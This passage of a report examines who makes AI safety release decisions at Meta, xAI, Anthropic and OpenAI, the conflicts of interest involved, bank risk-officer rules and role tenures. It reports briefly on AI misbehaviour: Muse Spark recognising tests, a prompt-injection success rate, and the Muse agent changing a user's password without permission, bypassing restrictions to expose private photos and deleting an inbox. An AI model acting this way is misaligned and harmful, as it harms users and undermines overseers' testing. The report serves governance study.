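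Once the protections are in place, research or product teams review the remaining risk, with help from other specialists "as needed". According to one passage of the framework, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" then makes the final decision, and can ask for more tests, require more protections or approve the model. A later passage, however, requires "the approval of the Chief AI Officer" for deployment.

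The two passages are consistent if the director can order more work alone but only Wang can approve a release. On a looser reading, the director could also approve one without him. The director has no veto on either reading. Meta's "or" allows Wang to go ahead alone, whereas Anthropic requires a joint decision.

The director and Wang must agree on the risk level, and the framework has no procedure for resolving a disagreement. If the director rated a model high risk and Wang rated it moderate, the director would be arguing with a supervisor. Wang must also make sure the director has enough staff, money and computing power. This commitment is useful, but it makes the director's resources depend on the person whose launches the director may want to delay.

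Meta's board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", and an internal governance team periodically reviews how the company manages risk. Neither has a stated power to stop a model. When the framework came out, Meta was still developing a procedure for staff to report breaches, anonymously if they wished. All reports will eventually reach the governance team, Wang and the director, so an employee who thinks Wang broke the rules will not be able to keep the complaint from him. Anthropic corrected a similar flaw by letting staff choose who receives a report.

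### The decision on Muse Spark

The first published decision under these rules concerned Muse Spark, a language model that Meta released in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* names the chief AI officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the "key decision-makers" on the model's risk level.

They rated the unprotected model high for chemical and biological risk. It had performed well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that it would help someone build a weapon. Meta trained it to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring for persistent misuse, and lowered the rating to moderate. According to the report, legal, policy, risk and compliance staff also took part in the review, a broader group than the framework alone guarantees.

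The decision-makers had to rely on tests that Muse Spark sometimes recognised as tests. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found more of this "evaluation awareness" in Muse Spark than in any model it had previously examined. In Meta's own checks, the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which involved dangerous abilities or the launch decision. Meta deserves credit for publishing the problem, but it made its own assessment of how much the problem mattered.

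The report does not name the Director of Alignment and Risk, but its contact is Summer Yue. 404 Media's *Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* refers to a "director of safety and alignment" at the superintelligence division. Clubic's French article *Meta a-t-elle précipité le lancement de Muse pour devancer un concurrent ?* identifies Yue as the person whose inbox was deleted in that incident, which happened in February 2026. Yue is therefore the most likely holder of the role, but no available source gives her that exact title.

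IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*, a community page and therefore a weak source, lists Yue as a former vice president of research at Scale AI. If both identifications are right, the two people who judge Meta's models had already worked together at Scale AI, which Wang founded. That may help them work quickly, but it makes the director look like a less independent check on Wang.

Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, who founded the security start-up Virtue AI, were joining Meta's division. None of them is known to have a role in release decisions.

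### Who delayed Muse

Muse, the product that Meta delayed in 2026, is a personal agent rather than a model. It can send emails, book travel and make payments for its users. Meta developed Muse Spark partly to run it.

No source identifies who decided to delay the launch. BOL News' *Meta launches AI agent that can send emails, make payments* reports that Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters the company had postponed the launch in April because it needed more time for security. In a 15 September post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), Zuckerberg credited the company as a whole, writing that "Meta delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security".

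There is more evidence about who ended the delay. The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* describes an August meeting between Zuckerberg, Wang and Nat Friedman, the head of AI products. Clubic credits the reporting to the *New York Times*. Instinct, a 14-person start-up, had released a similar agent that was becoming popular. According to three unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, Zuckerberg said Muse was ready to release despite the risks. Two of them said Wang and Friedman knew about problems in recent tests, including Muse changing a user's password without permission. Meta launched the agent in the United States on 8 September.

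A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to push for the release, and cited the months of delay as evidence of care. Both accounts can be partly true, since Meta may have had good reasons to hold Muse back in April and still have released it in August because of competition.

The delay did some good, since Meta spent the time on security. Shah said this work had helped Muse "cross the threshold" of safety needed for launch. But internal posts that Reuters reviewed show employees still reporting failures in launch week. In one case, Muse bypassed its restrictions and exposed a user's private photos. Clubic, citing 404 Media, reports that engineers were fixing flaws less than two weeks before launch, including one that could have let a user search Meta's internal databases. An unnamed source at Meta called the protections rushed. The posts are better evidence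 than unnamed sources' recollections because they were written at the time.

If the account of the August meeting is right, Zuckerberg made the decision on Muse, although Meta's framework gives him no stated role. He did not necessarily violate the framework, because it covers catastrophes, and a changed password or a leaked address is not one. Those risks fall under Meta's mandatory general launch review, but the framework does not specify who makes the final decision there. Wang may still have formal authority over catastrophic risk, but if Zuckerberg, as chief executive, can settle a launch date in a meeting with him, he could presumably do the same for a more dangerous model.

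The April report on Muse Spark had also set some of the relevant risks aside. Meta tested the model against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads. On one benchmark, 11.7% of the attacks succeeded against Muse Spark, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta called most of these agent tests a "forward-looking baseline" because its chatbot could not yet access users' outside accounts, but Muse can. The model may have improved by September, and a second agent checks what Muse plans to do, but the April result was a good reason for caution.

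Meta promised further reports if it used the model in substantially different ways. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* is one such report, and covers a later version that outside developers can build into their own agents. It is unclear whether Meta published a similar assessment of Muse before the launch.

Zuckerberg argues that companies don't need outside pressure to be careful, because people won't use agents that disobey them and developers face large legal claims if their models cause harm. This is plausible for failures that customers notice, such as a wrong purchase. It is less convincing for rare disasters, where a developer could release many risky models before anything went wrong. Even for visible failures, developers have a competing incentive to launch first. Muse had more than 6.6 million downloads by October, despite its problems.

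### xAI's unnamed risk owners

xAI has published four versions of its framework. In the first, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 20 February, it planned to give "risk owners" responsibility for reducing particular dangers. It suggested one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

The company planned to update the draft within three months but took six. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, describes designating risk owners as current practice but omits the three suggested areas. The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), came out on 31 December and also required risk owners to carry out periodic audits to enforce the framework and watch for serious incidents.

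Six months later, xAI no longer included the audits in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June and is the latest known version. Risk owners still reduce risks and monitor incidents, but xAI assigns compliance checks to unspecified "legal and compliance reviews". None of these versions names any risk owners or gives their number.

xAI may have appointed risk owners internally, so theirs is best described as an office with no publicly named holder. The person who approves a release is a different case. xAI writes that it will proceed only if a model's risks are "acceptable" and that the final decision reflects an overall judgement of the evidence, but it creates no office to make that judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made a similar distinction in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), where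 xAI scored 75% for defining risk owners but nothing for having an executive risk officer.

The lack of a designated decision-maker matters more as the rules become less exact. The August and December 2025 versions set two numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure. The second limit was very lenient, but anyone with the results could check whether a model met it. The June 2026 version contains neither number.

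xAI also loosened its emergency rules. In the February draft, it "would" temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. Since August 2025, it "may" do so. Someone at xAI has to make that choice, possibly within minutes, and the framework doesn't specify whether a risk owner can make it or has to find a more senior executive first.

### Dan Hendrycks, an adviser

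xAI named Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in July 2023. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Press reports described his pay from xAI as a symbolic one dollar, with no shares in the company. He later took a similar one-dollar advisory post at Scale AI, which Wang then ran. He also had a stake in Gray Swan, the start-up that Zico Kolter of OpenAI's safety committee advised, and said in 2024 that he would give it up.

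The pay arrangement removes an obvious conflict of interest, since Hendrycks gains nothing if xAI launches a model early. His post is not a designated safety decision role, because xAI's frameworks give advisers no part in release decisions and do not require the company to consult them. He can warn Musk privately, or resign and criticise the company in public, but he cannot delay a model's release.

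His influence is easier to see in xAI's choice of tests. The Center for AI Safety helped create MASK and a test of hazardous knowledge called WMDP, and xAI used both in its 2025 frameworks. The June 2026 version names no specific benchmark. This might mean xAI now listens to him less, or only that the company wants to be able to change its tests without rewriting the document. Whether he still advises xAI is unconfirmed.

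### Departures and the merger with SpaceX

CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety staff, including its head of product safety, had announced they were leaving. None of them is known to have been a risk owner. In February, The Verge quoted an unnamed former employee as calling safety "a dead org" at xAI.

Musk replied that safety is everyone's job at his companies, not the work of a separate department that exists to reassure outsiders. He and the former employee both describe a company without a strong central safety team, but they disagree about whether that is dangerous. Musk has a point that a department without power achieves little. But if everyone is responsible for safety, it is hard to hold any one person accountable for a bad release. xAI itself said it has risk owners "to foster accountability".

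SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. It is unconfirmed whether SpaceX's board or officers took on a role in xAI's safety decisions. xAI LLC issued the June framework in its own name, and the text does not mention SpaceX. Because Musk controls both companies, he is the person most likely to make the final decision on a release, but neither company has published a rule giving him that role. The June framework came out after the departures and the acquisition, so xAI could have used it to say who was now responsible for each risk.

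## Holding a safety decision role alongside another job

Most of the people known to have held a safety decision role at these seven companies had another job at the same time. Some led research, and others ran operations or products, worked in policy and lobbying, or had a job outside the company. No company's published framework is known to forbid this. US rules for large banks, by contrast, protect a chief risk officer's objectivity through requirements on pay and direct reporting to the board.

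### Four kinds of second job

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's last known Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), is also its chief science officer. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* describes him as heading scientific research and technical development, so he helps judge models that come at least partly from his own work.

Lila Ibrahim is Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, a job that includes keeping plans on schedule. When last confirmed, she also co-chaired the company's Responsibility and Safety Council.

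If Helen King still co-chairs the same council, she holds a safety decision role alongside a policy and lobbying one. Google moved her team into its Global Affairs division in 2026. The risk is that an executive judges models while having an interest in what the law requires of those judgements.

A chief executive can have that conflict without holding a second title. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares its release decisions with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in November he proposed principles for AI legislation. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

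Anthropic had already given a few congressional offices a draft bill. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. Amodei's company was therefore helping to write the conditions under which a court could overrule him. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking a model, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

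Zico Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon and chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on new models, including Astra, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会* (凤凰网, 2026). His university job gives him little reason to favour a launch, but it leaves him less time to find out what is going on inside OpenAI.

The Week says Kaplan is also an associate professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares* says he has been a professor there since 2012. How much he still does there is unconfirmed, but the university job probably matters much less to his safety role than his research post does.

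### Who reviews whose work

Self-review means judging your own work or your staff's. Suppose a developer requires its chief executive and its safety officer to decide together whether to release a model, much as Anthropic does. Staff test whether the new model can solve biology laboratory problems. A score of 50% would trigger stronger safeguards, and the model scores 44%. The testers suspect that the model can do more than their tests showed, so they ask for three more weeks, but the launch is in ten days.

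| Step | The officer also leads research | The officer has no research post |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | Researchers under the officer | Researchers under a head of research |
| Who tests it | Testers under the officer | Testers under the officer |
| Who advises on the result | Senior researchers under the officer | Senior researchers under the head of research |
| Who decides | The officer and the chief executive | The officer and the chief executive |

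An officer who also leads research is involved in every step. Granting the three weeks means delaying a project the officer planned, and the advice comes from people whose careers the officer controls. Even an honest officer can get this wrong, because someone who chose the training data and expected a score in the low forties will find 44% reassuring and may see little reason to look further.

If the officer has no research post, the head of research can still oppose the delay, but has to persuade someone who didn't build the model. A disagreement between them would go to the chief executive. The testers report to the officer in both cases, so the officer still reviews some work by their own staff. A weak test can let a dangerous model through even if everyone reads the result fairly. The company would have to put the testers under somebody else to remove this problem too. The chief executive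 manages everyone and wants a successful launch, so part of the conflict remains either way.

Separating the roles also has a disadvantage in this example. Suppose the researchers plan another round of training that will probably raise the model's biology score. The officer who leads research knows about it because they approved the plan, while the officer without a research post finds out only if somebody mentions it.

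Kaplan's known duties look like those of the officer who leads research. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) lists technical research, model evaluation and risk reduction among them. If he is still RSO, he could help train, test and make decisions about the same model. His roles don't show whether he did all three for any release, or how he judged the evidence.

Sam McCandlish, his predecessor as RSO, may be in a similar position. The Week describes him as responsible for the technical design of Anthropic's systems and for the policies meant to reduce their risks. No known company document confirms that he has policy duties again, and the description may be left over from his time as RSO.

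### The case for combining the jobs

The best reason to combine the two jobs is probably that a safety officer outside research depends on researchers for information. A head of research sees results as they come in and knows which shortcuts the team took. Kaplan is best known for his work on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train larger ones on more data. Anthropic has required staff to forecast how a model's abilities will grow before the next round of tests, and few people are better qualified than Kaplan to check such a forecast.

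The head of research also has authority over engineers, and can order a change to the training data the same day a test turns up a problem. A separate officer has to persuade someone else to order it.

Safety staff who work alongside the people developing the models can raise problems early, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out. Early warning was one of Mark Chen's reasons for putting OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, who also has research duties.

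Two events fit this argument. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 before its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI had reviewed it. The board's separation from the product team did not prevent this. In August 2026, a few weeks after Glaese took over, OpenAI paused some training to add safeguards. This is what one would expect if an executive with both jobs can make researchers accept a delay, though her part in the decision is unknown.

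### The case for a separate officer

An officer without a stake in the launch loses much less by recommending a delay. After Anthropic went public in November, Forbes valued each founder's stake at more than $20 billion, according to The Week. At that value, a 1% fall in the share price would cost Kaplan at least $200 million on paper. A company could instead pay a separate officer a fixed salary, with no shares and no bonus for launching on time.

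It could also protect the officer's job by letting only the board dismiss the officer, or by giving the post a fixed term. The officer could then report an unwelcome result without much fear of the chief executive. None of the seven companies is known to give a safety officer either protection.

In an article about OpenAI, Tom's Guide argues that a separate safety team can resist colleagues who are trying to build a more capable model, and that it is less clear who will do this once a company combines the two jobs.

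The clearest known request for a delay by a named role holder came from Kolter, who has no job inside OpenAI. He testified that his committee had twice formally asked the company for a delay. At Meta, by contrast, Alexandr Wang both leads model development and approves releases. Press accounts of the August 2026 meeting about launching the Muse agent mention Wang, Mark Zuckerberg and the head of AI products, but no separate safety officer. The Muse case is only weak evidence for separating the safety role from other jobs, because the known problems with Muse fell outside Meta's framework for catastrophic risks.

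### Facts that fit both

Kaplan held both posts in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Supporters of combining the posts can argue that a researcher who understood the model was well placed to choose caution. But Anthropic also narrowed the security standard that month, which critics can cite as a reason to separate them.

Anthropic may have taken another such step just before its flotation. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The source is weak because an AI wrote the Swedish article from the headline and opening of a *Financial Times* report. If it is right, executives with very large shareholdings took a safety measure at an awkward time for the share price. But the policy may have required them to, or a separate officer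 might have acted sooner.

Outside reviews have also lent some support to both sides. According to Mowshowitz, METR thought the method behind an Anthropic risk report needed more scrutiny but agreed, as far as it could tell, that the risk was low.

Kaplan's shares give him a reason to want a launch, but he would also be harder to remove than a hired officer because he is one of seven founders who together control half the general shareholder vote. He may already have some of the job security that a separate officer would need a rule to get.

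### The rule for large banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, requires bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with assets of $100 billion or more to have a chief risk officer. The officer oversees company-wide risk limits, checks that staff keep to them, and tests the controls, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023). The Federal Reserve adopted the rule in 2014, and the regulation it belongs to was still in the Code in July 2026.

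The rule requires the bank to make the officer's pay and other incentives "consistent with providing an objective assessment of the risks taken". The officer reports to the chief executive and also directly to the board's risk committee, so the chief executive can't easily keep an unwelcome warning from the directors. The committee must receive a report at least every quarter.

The committee must deal only with risk and keep full records of its decisions. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chair can't have worked for the company in the past three years or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time.

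AI developers meet parts of this standard. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the RSO report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter, which is close to the bank rule. OpenAI has moved away from it, since the Preparedness team no longer produces a monthly report for the board.

Kolter meets the requirement that the chair of a bank's risk committee not be an employee. Daniela Amodei would not, because she is Anthropic's president as well as the chair of its board, according to Anthropic's prospectus. Being the chief executive's sister would also disqualify her. The two known members of Anthropic's own safety and risk committee, however, don't work for the company.

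The bank rule relies heavily on the second route to the directors. It does not explicitly forbid the chief risk officer from having another job, protect the officer from dismissal, or give the officer a veto over a particular loan or trade. An AI developer could adopt the second route without taking away anyone's research post.

The rule for foreign banks is a useful comparison because it keeps the risk officer close to the business but gives them a separate reporting line. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a foreign bank's US chief risk officer to work at its US operations and to report to both the US risk committee and the global head of risk. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a safety officer who works next to the researchers but reports to the board as well as to management.

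### Three lines of defence

Many companies in finance and other industries divide risk work into "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes how AI developers could do the same. It divides the duties as follows.

1. **Research and product teams** build the models and manage the risks that come with them. Final responsibility lies with an executive such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer.
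2. **Risk and compliance staff** help those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. A chief risk officer is accountable for the process.
3. **Internal auditors** check everyone else's work. They are independent of management and report to the board.

Anthropic's two known RSOs held almost exactly the jobs Schuett uses as examples of the first line. McCandlish was chief technology officer and Kaplan is chief science officer. As RSO, each also had to do much of what Schuett assigns to the chief risk officer, so each had to challenge work he was responsible for. Wang is in the same position at Meta.

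Schuett warns that splitting the top responsibility for risk between several executives can dilute it. He also thinks developers should generally avoid giving the second line's duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. On that view, Google moved King's testers away from the people who build Gemini but to the wrong place, since Global Affairs is largely a policy division.

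Internal auditors matter most to part-time directors such as Kolter. Schuett argues that directors depend heavily on what executives tell them and need an independent ally inside the company. Microsoft has internal auditors who oversee its framework, but in 2022 Schuett found that research labs usually had none.

Outside reviewers can do some of this work. Schuett recommends them only as an addition to internal audit, because they may lack context, companies may not want to share sensitive information with them, and their reviews cover only a short period.

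OpenAI's embedded assessors illustrate these limits. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to an NPR report, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. An internal auditor who answered to the board should not need management's permission to talk to staff.

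Criticisms of the three-lines model support both sides of the argument about combined posts. Arndorfer and Minto, cited by Schuett, argue that risk staff are often too close to the people making the profits, which is a reason for more separation. They also argue that risk staff often lack the skills to challenge those people, which is a reason to choose someone from research. Other critics note that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them.

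In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The sample is small, though, and managers' impressions of risk may be wrong.

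### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between banking and AI development is the supply of expertise. The Federal Reserve can insist on a chief risk officer with experience at large financial firms because many such people exist, whereas Schuett describes AI risk management as a profession in its infancy. An AI developer that ruled out everyone with a research post might end up with an officer who has no conflict of interest but can't tell whether a test result is reliable. This favours combined posts, at least until more people have the necessary experience.

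Banks can also set limits more easily, because they can cap their exposure to one borrower and check the figure every day. An AI safety officer often has to estimate what people will be able to do with a model before anyone outside the company has used it. That estimate depends heavily on judgement, so it matters more whether the officer wants a particular answer.

The bank rule doesn't require a chief risk officer to approve individual transactions, so copying it would not ensure that an independent person looks at a model before a developer publishes its weights. A bank's chief risk officer mostly oversees day-to-day business, and the bank can sell or write off a bad loan, but a developer can't get published weights back.

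The pay rule may not suit AI companies well either. Tying a bank officer's pay to the bank's long-term health can encourage caution because shareholders lose money if the bank fails. But people outside an AI company could bear most of the harm from a dangerous model while the company survived. Schuett notes that risk teams at large technology companies have mostly dealt with threats to the business, such as lawsuits and reputational damage. Long-term shares would give a safety officer a reason to avoid those threats, but a weaker reason to prevent harm that costs the company little.

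A bank can't remove its chief risk officer's reporting line to the board just to make a reorganisation easier. OpenAI was able to merge its safety teams with research in July 2026 without breaking its own framework, and it could have rewritten the framework if the merger had conflicted with it.

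## How long holders served and where they went next

Six people have finished a term in a safety decision role with reasonably certain start and end dates. Their terms ranged from about four months to about 20, with a median of 8.5. Five of the six served at OpenAI, so the figures describe that company much better than the industry. Only Johannes Heidecke left his company when his term ended.

| Role | Holder | Start | End | Months | How the term ended | Next post |
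|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Sam McCandlish | 19 September 2023 | 15 October 2024 | 13 | Reassignment | Stayed chief technology officer; later chief architect |
| OpenAI: Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 | July 2024 | 9 | Reassignment | Research on AI reasoning |
| OpenAI: Head of Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | About 24 March 2025 | 8 | Reassignment | Intern on a healthcare team |
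| OpenAI: Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | 3 February 2026 | End of July 2026, disputed | 6 | Removal of duties, disputed | Risks of self-improving AI |
| OpenAI: head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | November 2024, or mid-2024 | July 2026 | 20 | Departure | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI: chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Bret Taylor | 28 May 2024 | 16 September 2024 | 4 | Replacement by design | Stayed chair of OpenAI's board |

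### How far to trust the median

McCandlish served 392 days (12.9 months), Scandinaro 178 days (5.8 months) and Taylor 111 days (3.6 months). These month figures are the number of days divided by 30.44, the average length of a month. The exact dates are not known for the other three holders, so their lengths are counts of calendar months. McCandlish's end date is based on Anthropic's October 2024 announcement of its new policy, which named both him and his successor, Jared Kaplan.

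From shortest to longest, the six terms lasted 4, 6, 8, 9, 13 and 20 months. The median is 8.5 months, and the mean is 10 because Heidecke's 20-month term pulls it up. He may have started in mid-2024, which would make his term about 24 months, but the median would stay the same because his term is the longest either way.

The length of Scandinaro's term is the least certain. Chen, reporting for Engadget on Heidecke's exit in July, wrote that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness, so Scandinaro served at least five months. The Next Web puts his full term at "around five months", though the time from 3 February to the end of July is closer to six. If he kept the whole job, as OpenAI's denial might imply, he is still in the role after ten months. The remaining five terms have a median of nine months.

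Taylor's term also differs from the others because he led a committee with a 90-day task. Without him and Scandinaro, the median rises to 11 months.

Two more terms have ended, but their exact lengths are unknown. Lilian Weng's start date as OpenAI's head of safety systems is unconfirmed. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the Safety Advisory Group from about February 2025 and left OpenAI in July 2026, but she may have stepped down as chair earlier, so her term lasted between 2 and 17 months. Including these two terms would put the median between 7 and 11 months, depending on their lengths.

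The count includes heads and chairs but not ordinary committee members. Seven of the nine founding members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, including Taylor, had left it by 16 September 2024. Adding the six besides Taylor would bring the median time served below four months, mostly because of one decision to change the committee.

Six terms are too few to estimate the typical term precisely. If they were a random sample of all such terms, each would have an even chance of being longer or shorter than the true median, and all six would fall on the same side of it about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶, or 1 in 32). That would give about 97% confidence only that the true median lies between 4 and 20 months.

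Even that is too generous, because the sample isn't random. Three of the six people held the same post under the same chief executive. Reporters also follow OpenAI closely, while a change of chair on one of Google DeepMind's councils might leave no public record.

### Terms that are still running

| Role | Holder | Counted from | Months by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: chair of the Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter | 16 September 2024 | 27 |
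| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan | 15 October 2024 | 26, if he still holds the post |
| Meta: Chief AI Officer | Alexandr Wang | 8 April 2026, when Meta gave the office its safety role | 8 |
| OpenAI: head of safety | Saachi Jain | July 2026 | 5 |

These four terms are still running, so they don't belong in the same median as the completed ones. Ignoring them would also be misleading, because when a post is new, the terms that have already ended are bound to be the shorter ones. Anthropic's post, for example, is little more than three years old, so nobody could have completed a four-year term there.

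Kolter and Kaplan have served longer than any of the six holders whose terms have ended. Including them raises the median from 8.5 to 11 months, and it would stay at 11 however much longer they served. Adding Jain and Wang at their current 5 and 8 months would lower it back to 8.5, but that would count their unfinished terms as finished. If Jain and Wang each went on to serve two years, the median of all ten would be 16.5 months.

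The 26-month figure for Kaplan is uncertain because no source confirms that he is still the officer. If he has handed over the post, his term should be counted among those that have ended, and its length is unknown.

OpenAI still gave Kolter's committee an oversight role in its 18 November post on managing risk. The post doesn't name a chair, but there is no sign that anyone has replaced him.

Other holders have no confirmed start date. Shane Legg was leading Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council by April 2025. If he still leads it, he has served at least 20 months, the length of the longest completed term. Peter DeSantis has run Amazon's model team for roughly 11 months, but his start date and his role in release decisions are both partly inferred.

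### Months without a named holder

A short term does less damage if a successor is ready. OpenAI had no announced Head of Preparedness for more than ten months, from about 24 March 2025 to 3 February 2026, which is longer than any of the three holders served. That gap is a little over a quarter of the time since OpenAI created the job. If the post has been empty again since July, the total rises to nearly two-fifths.

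Most of the gap came before OpenAI advertised the job. The company listed it in December and filled it on 3 February, according to Tang. OpenAI may have searched privately before December, but the quick hire suggests a shortage of candidates was not the main reason for the gap.

The other handovers left no known gap. Kaplan succeeded McCandlish directly, Kolter took over the committee on the day Taylor left it, and Jain replaced Heidecke, at first as interim head. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group may have been vacant since Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, or the company may have filled it without publicly naming her successor.

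A company can also close a team when its leader leaves. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team that October when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Next Web. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months. None of these teams' leaders held a designated safety decision role. The safety systems team, whose head has a role in OpenAI's framework, continued after both Weng and Heidecke left. The current framework doesn't mention the Head of Preparedness, and whether that post still exists is disputed. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that giving a post a written role makes it somewhat harder to abolish.

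### What the companies had promised

The six terms ended in four ways. No company is known to have promised any of the six people a fixed term or protection from removal.

Three terms ended when the company moved the holder to another internal role. Anthropic's clearest promise is to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, but it can replace the person in that role at any time. Williams and Freund trace the commitment to appoint an officer from the first policy through version 2.2, and the 2025 edition commits Anthropic to "maintaining the position". Anthropic announced McCandlish's replacement immediately, and the press covered it, including in Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks*.

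OpenAI was less open about Mądry. It told staff that it had given him another role in its research organisation, and Palazzolo made the news public the following week in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. That headline and the word "removed" in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* suggest that he lost the job against his will, but neither article establishes whether he asked for the move. Candela described his own move as a choice, and it became public three weeks later through his LinkedIn post.

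Heidecke's departure is the only one of the six in which the holder left the company. OpenAI's framework does not commit the company to announcing the departure of a head of safety systems and naming a successor within a set time. Still, staff and the public knew that Heidecke was leaving before his reported last day, and an interim successor had already been named.

OpenAI replaced Taylor as chair when it redesigned the committee. The board's 90-day deadline for the committee's review passed on 26 August 2024, and the new membership followed three weeks later. The deadline did not apply to Taylor's time as chair, so OpenAI had not told the public in advance that he would step down. The change probably strengthened oversight despite Taylor's short term, because the chief executive and the employees left the committee at the same time.

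OpenAI also planned for regular turnover in the Safety Advisory Group. The group's one-year terms are the only fixed terms known for any safety decision role at the seven companies. The terms set a date for reconsidering the chair, but no known rule stops management from replacing the chair sooner.

Outsiders have the most trouble seeing when a holder loses the duties, because the holder may keep the title and salary and stay at the company. If the *Financial Times* was right about the Preparedness team, this happened to Scandinaro. OpenAI had not promised to keep the duties together or to give notice before dividing them. The report appeared about two weeks after the change. All three heads of Preparedness thus lost or gave up the job without a public announcement from OpenAI, and outsiders learned of each change one to three weeks after it happened.

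The agreement with California gives the powers of Kolter's committee more protection than any of these posts had. But it does not specify who can remove Kolter or require notice of a new chair.

Members of Anthropic's newer board committee on safety and risk may have more secure positions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed one of them, Vas Narasimhan, and under Anthropic's prospectus the Trust, rather than the chief executive, can remove the directors it elects. KSL reports that once most of the co-founders have gone and their special voting shares no longer exist, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. That would be almost twice as long as the longest term that has ended so far, but the rule might not take effect for many years.

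### Where the holders went

Five of the six stayed at their companies, and two of them afterwards worked mainly on building more capable models. McCandlish was already doing this work while he was Anthropic's safety officer, and Expansión now describes him as responsible for preparing ever larger models. Mądry moved from testing models to research that could make them more capable.

Candela moved to a product area far from the most advanced models. Scandinaro's new work still concerns severe risks, and The Next Web calls it a narrower brief but "on most accounts a harder one". Taylor stayed closest to his old role because he kept chairing the full board, which oversaw launches along with the committee.

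None of the six is known to have moved to a regulator, an outside evaluator or another developer. Of the people whose dates in the role are less certain, Weng joined the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and Agarwal's next job is unconfirmed.

A former head who stays at the company can help safety by explaining old decisions to a successor and recognizing when a new test is weaker than the one it replaces. But a head who expects to stay also has to think about their next job, and at OpenAI the managers who receive the safety findings can influence it. The moves don't show that this affected anyone's judgement. Most of these people had worked in research or engineering before and might have returned to it anyway.

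### Comparing them with other professions

Chief risk officers at banks and chief information security officers are natural comparisons, but "tenure" can mean either the length of completed terms or the time current officers have served so far. A survey of people now in the job would measure the latter.

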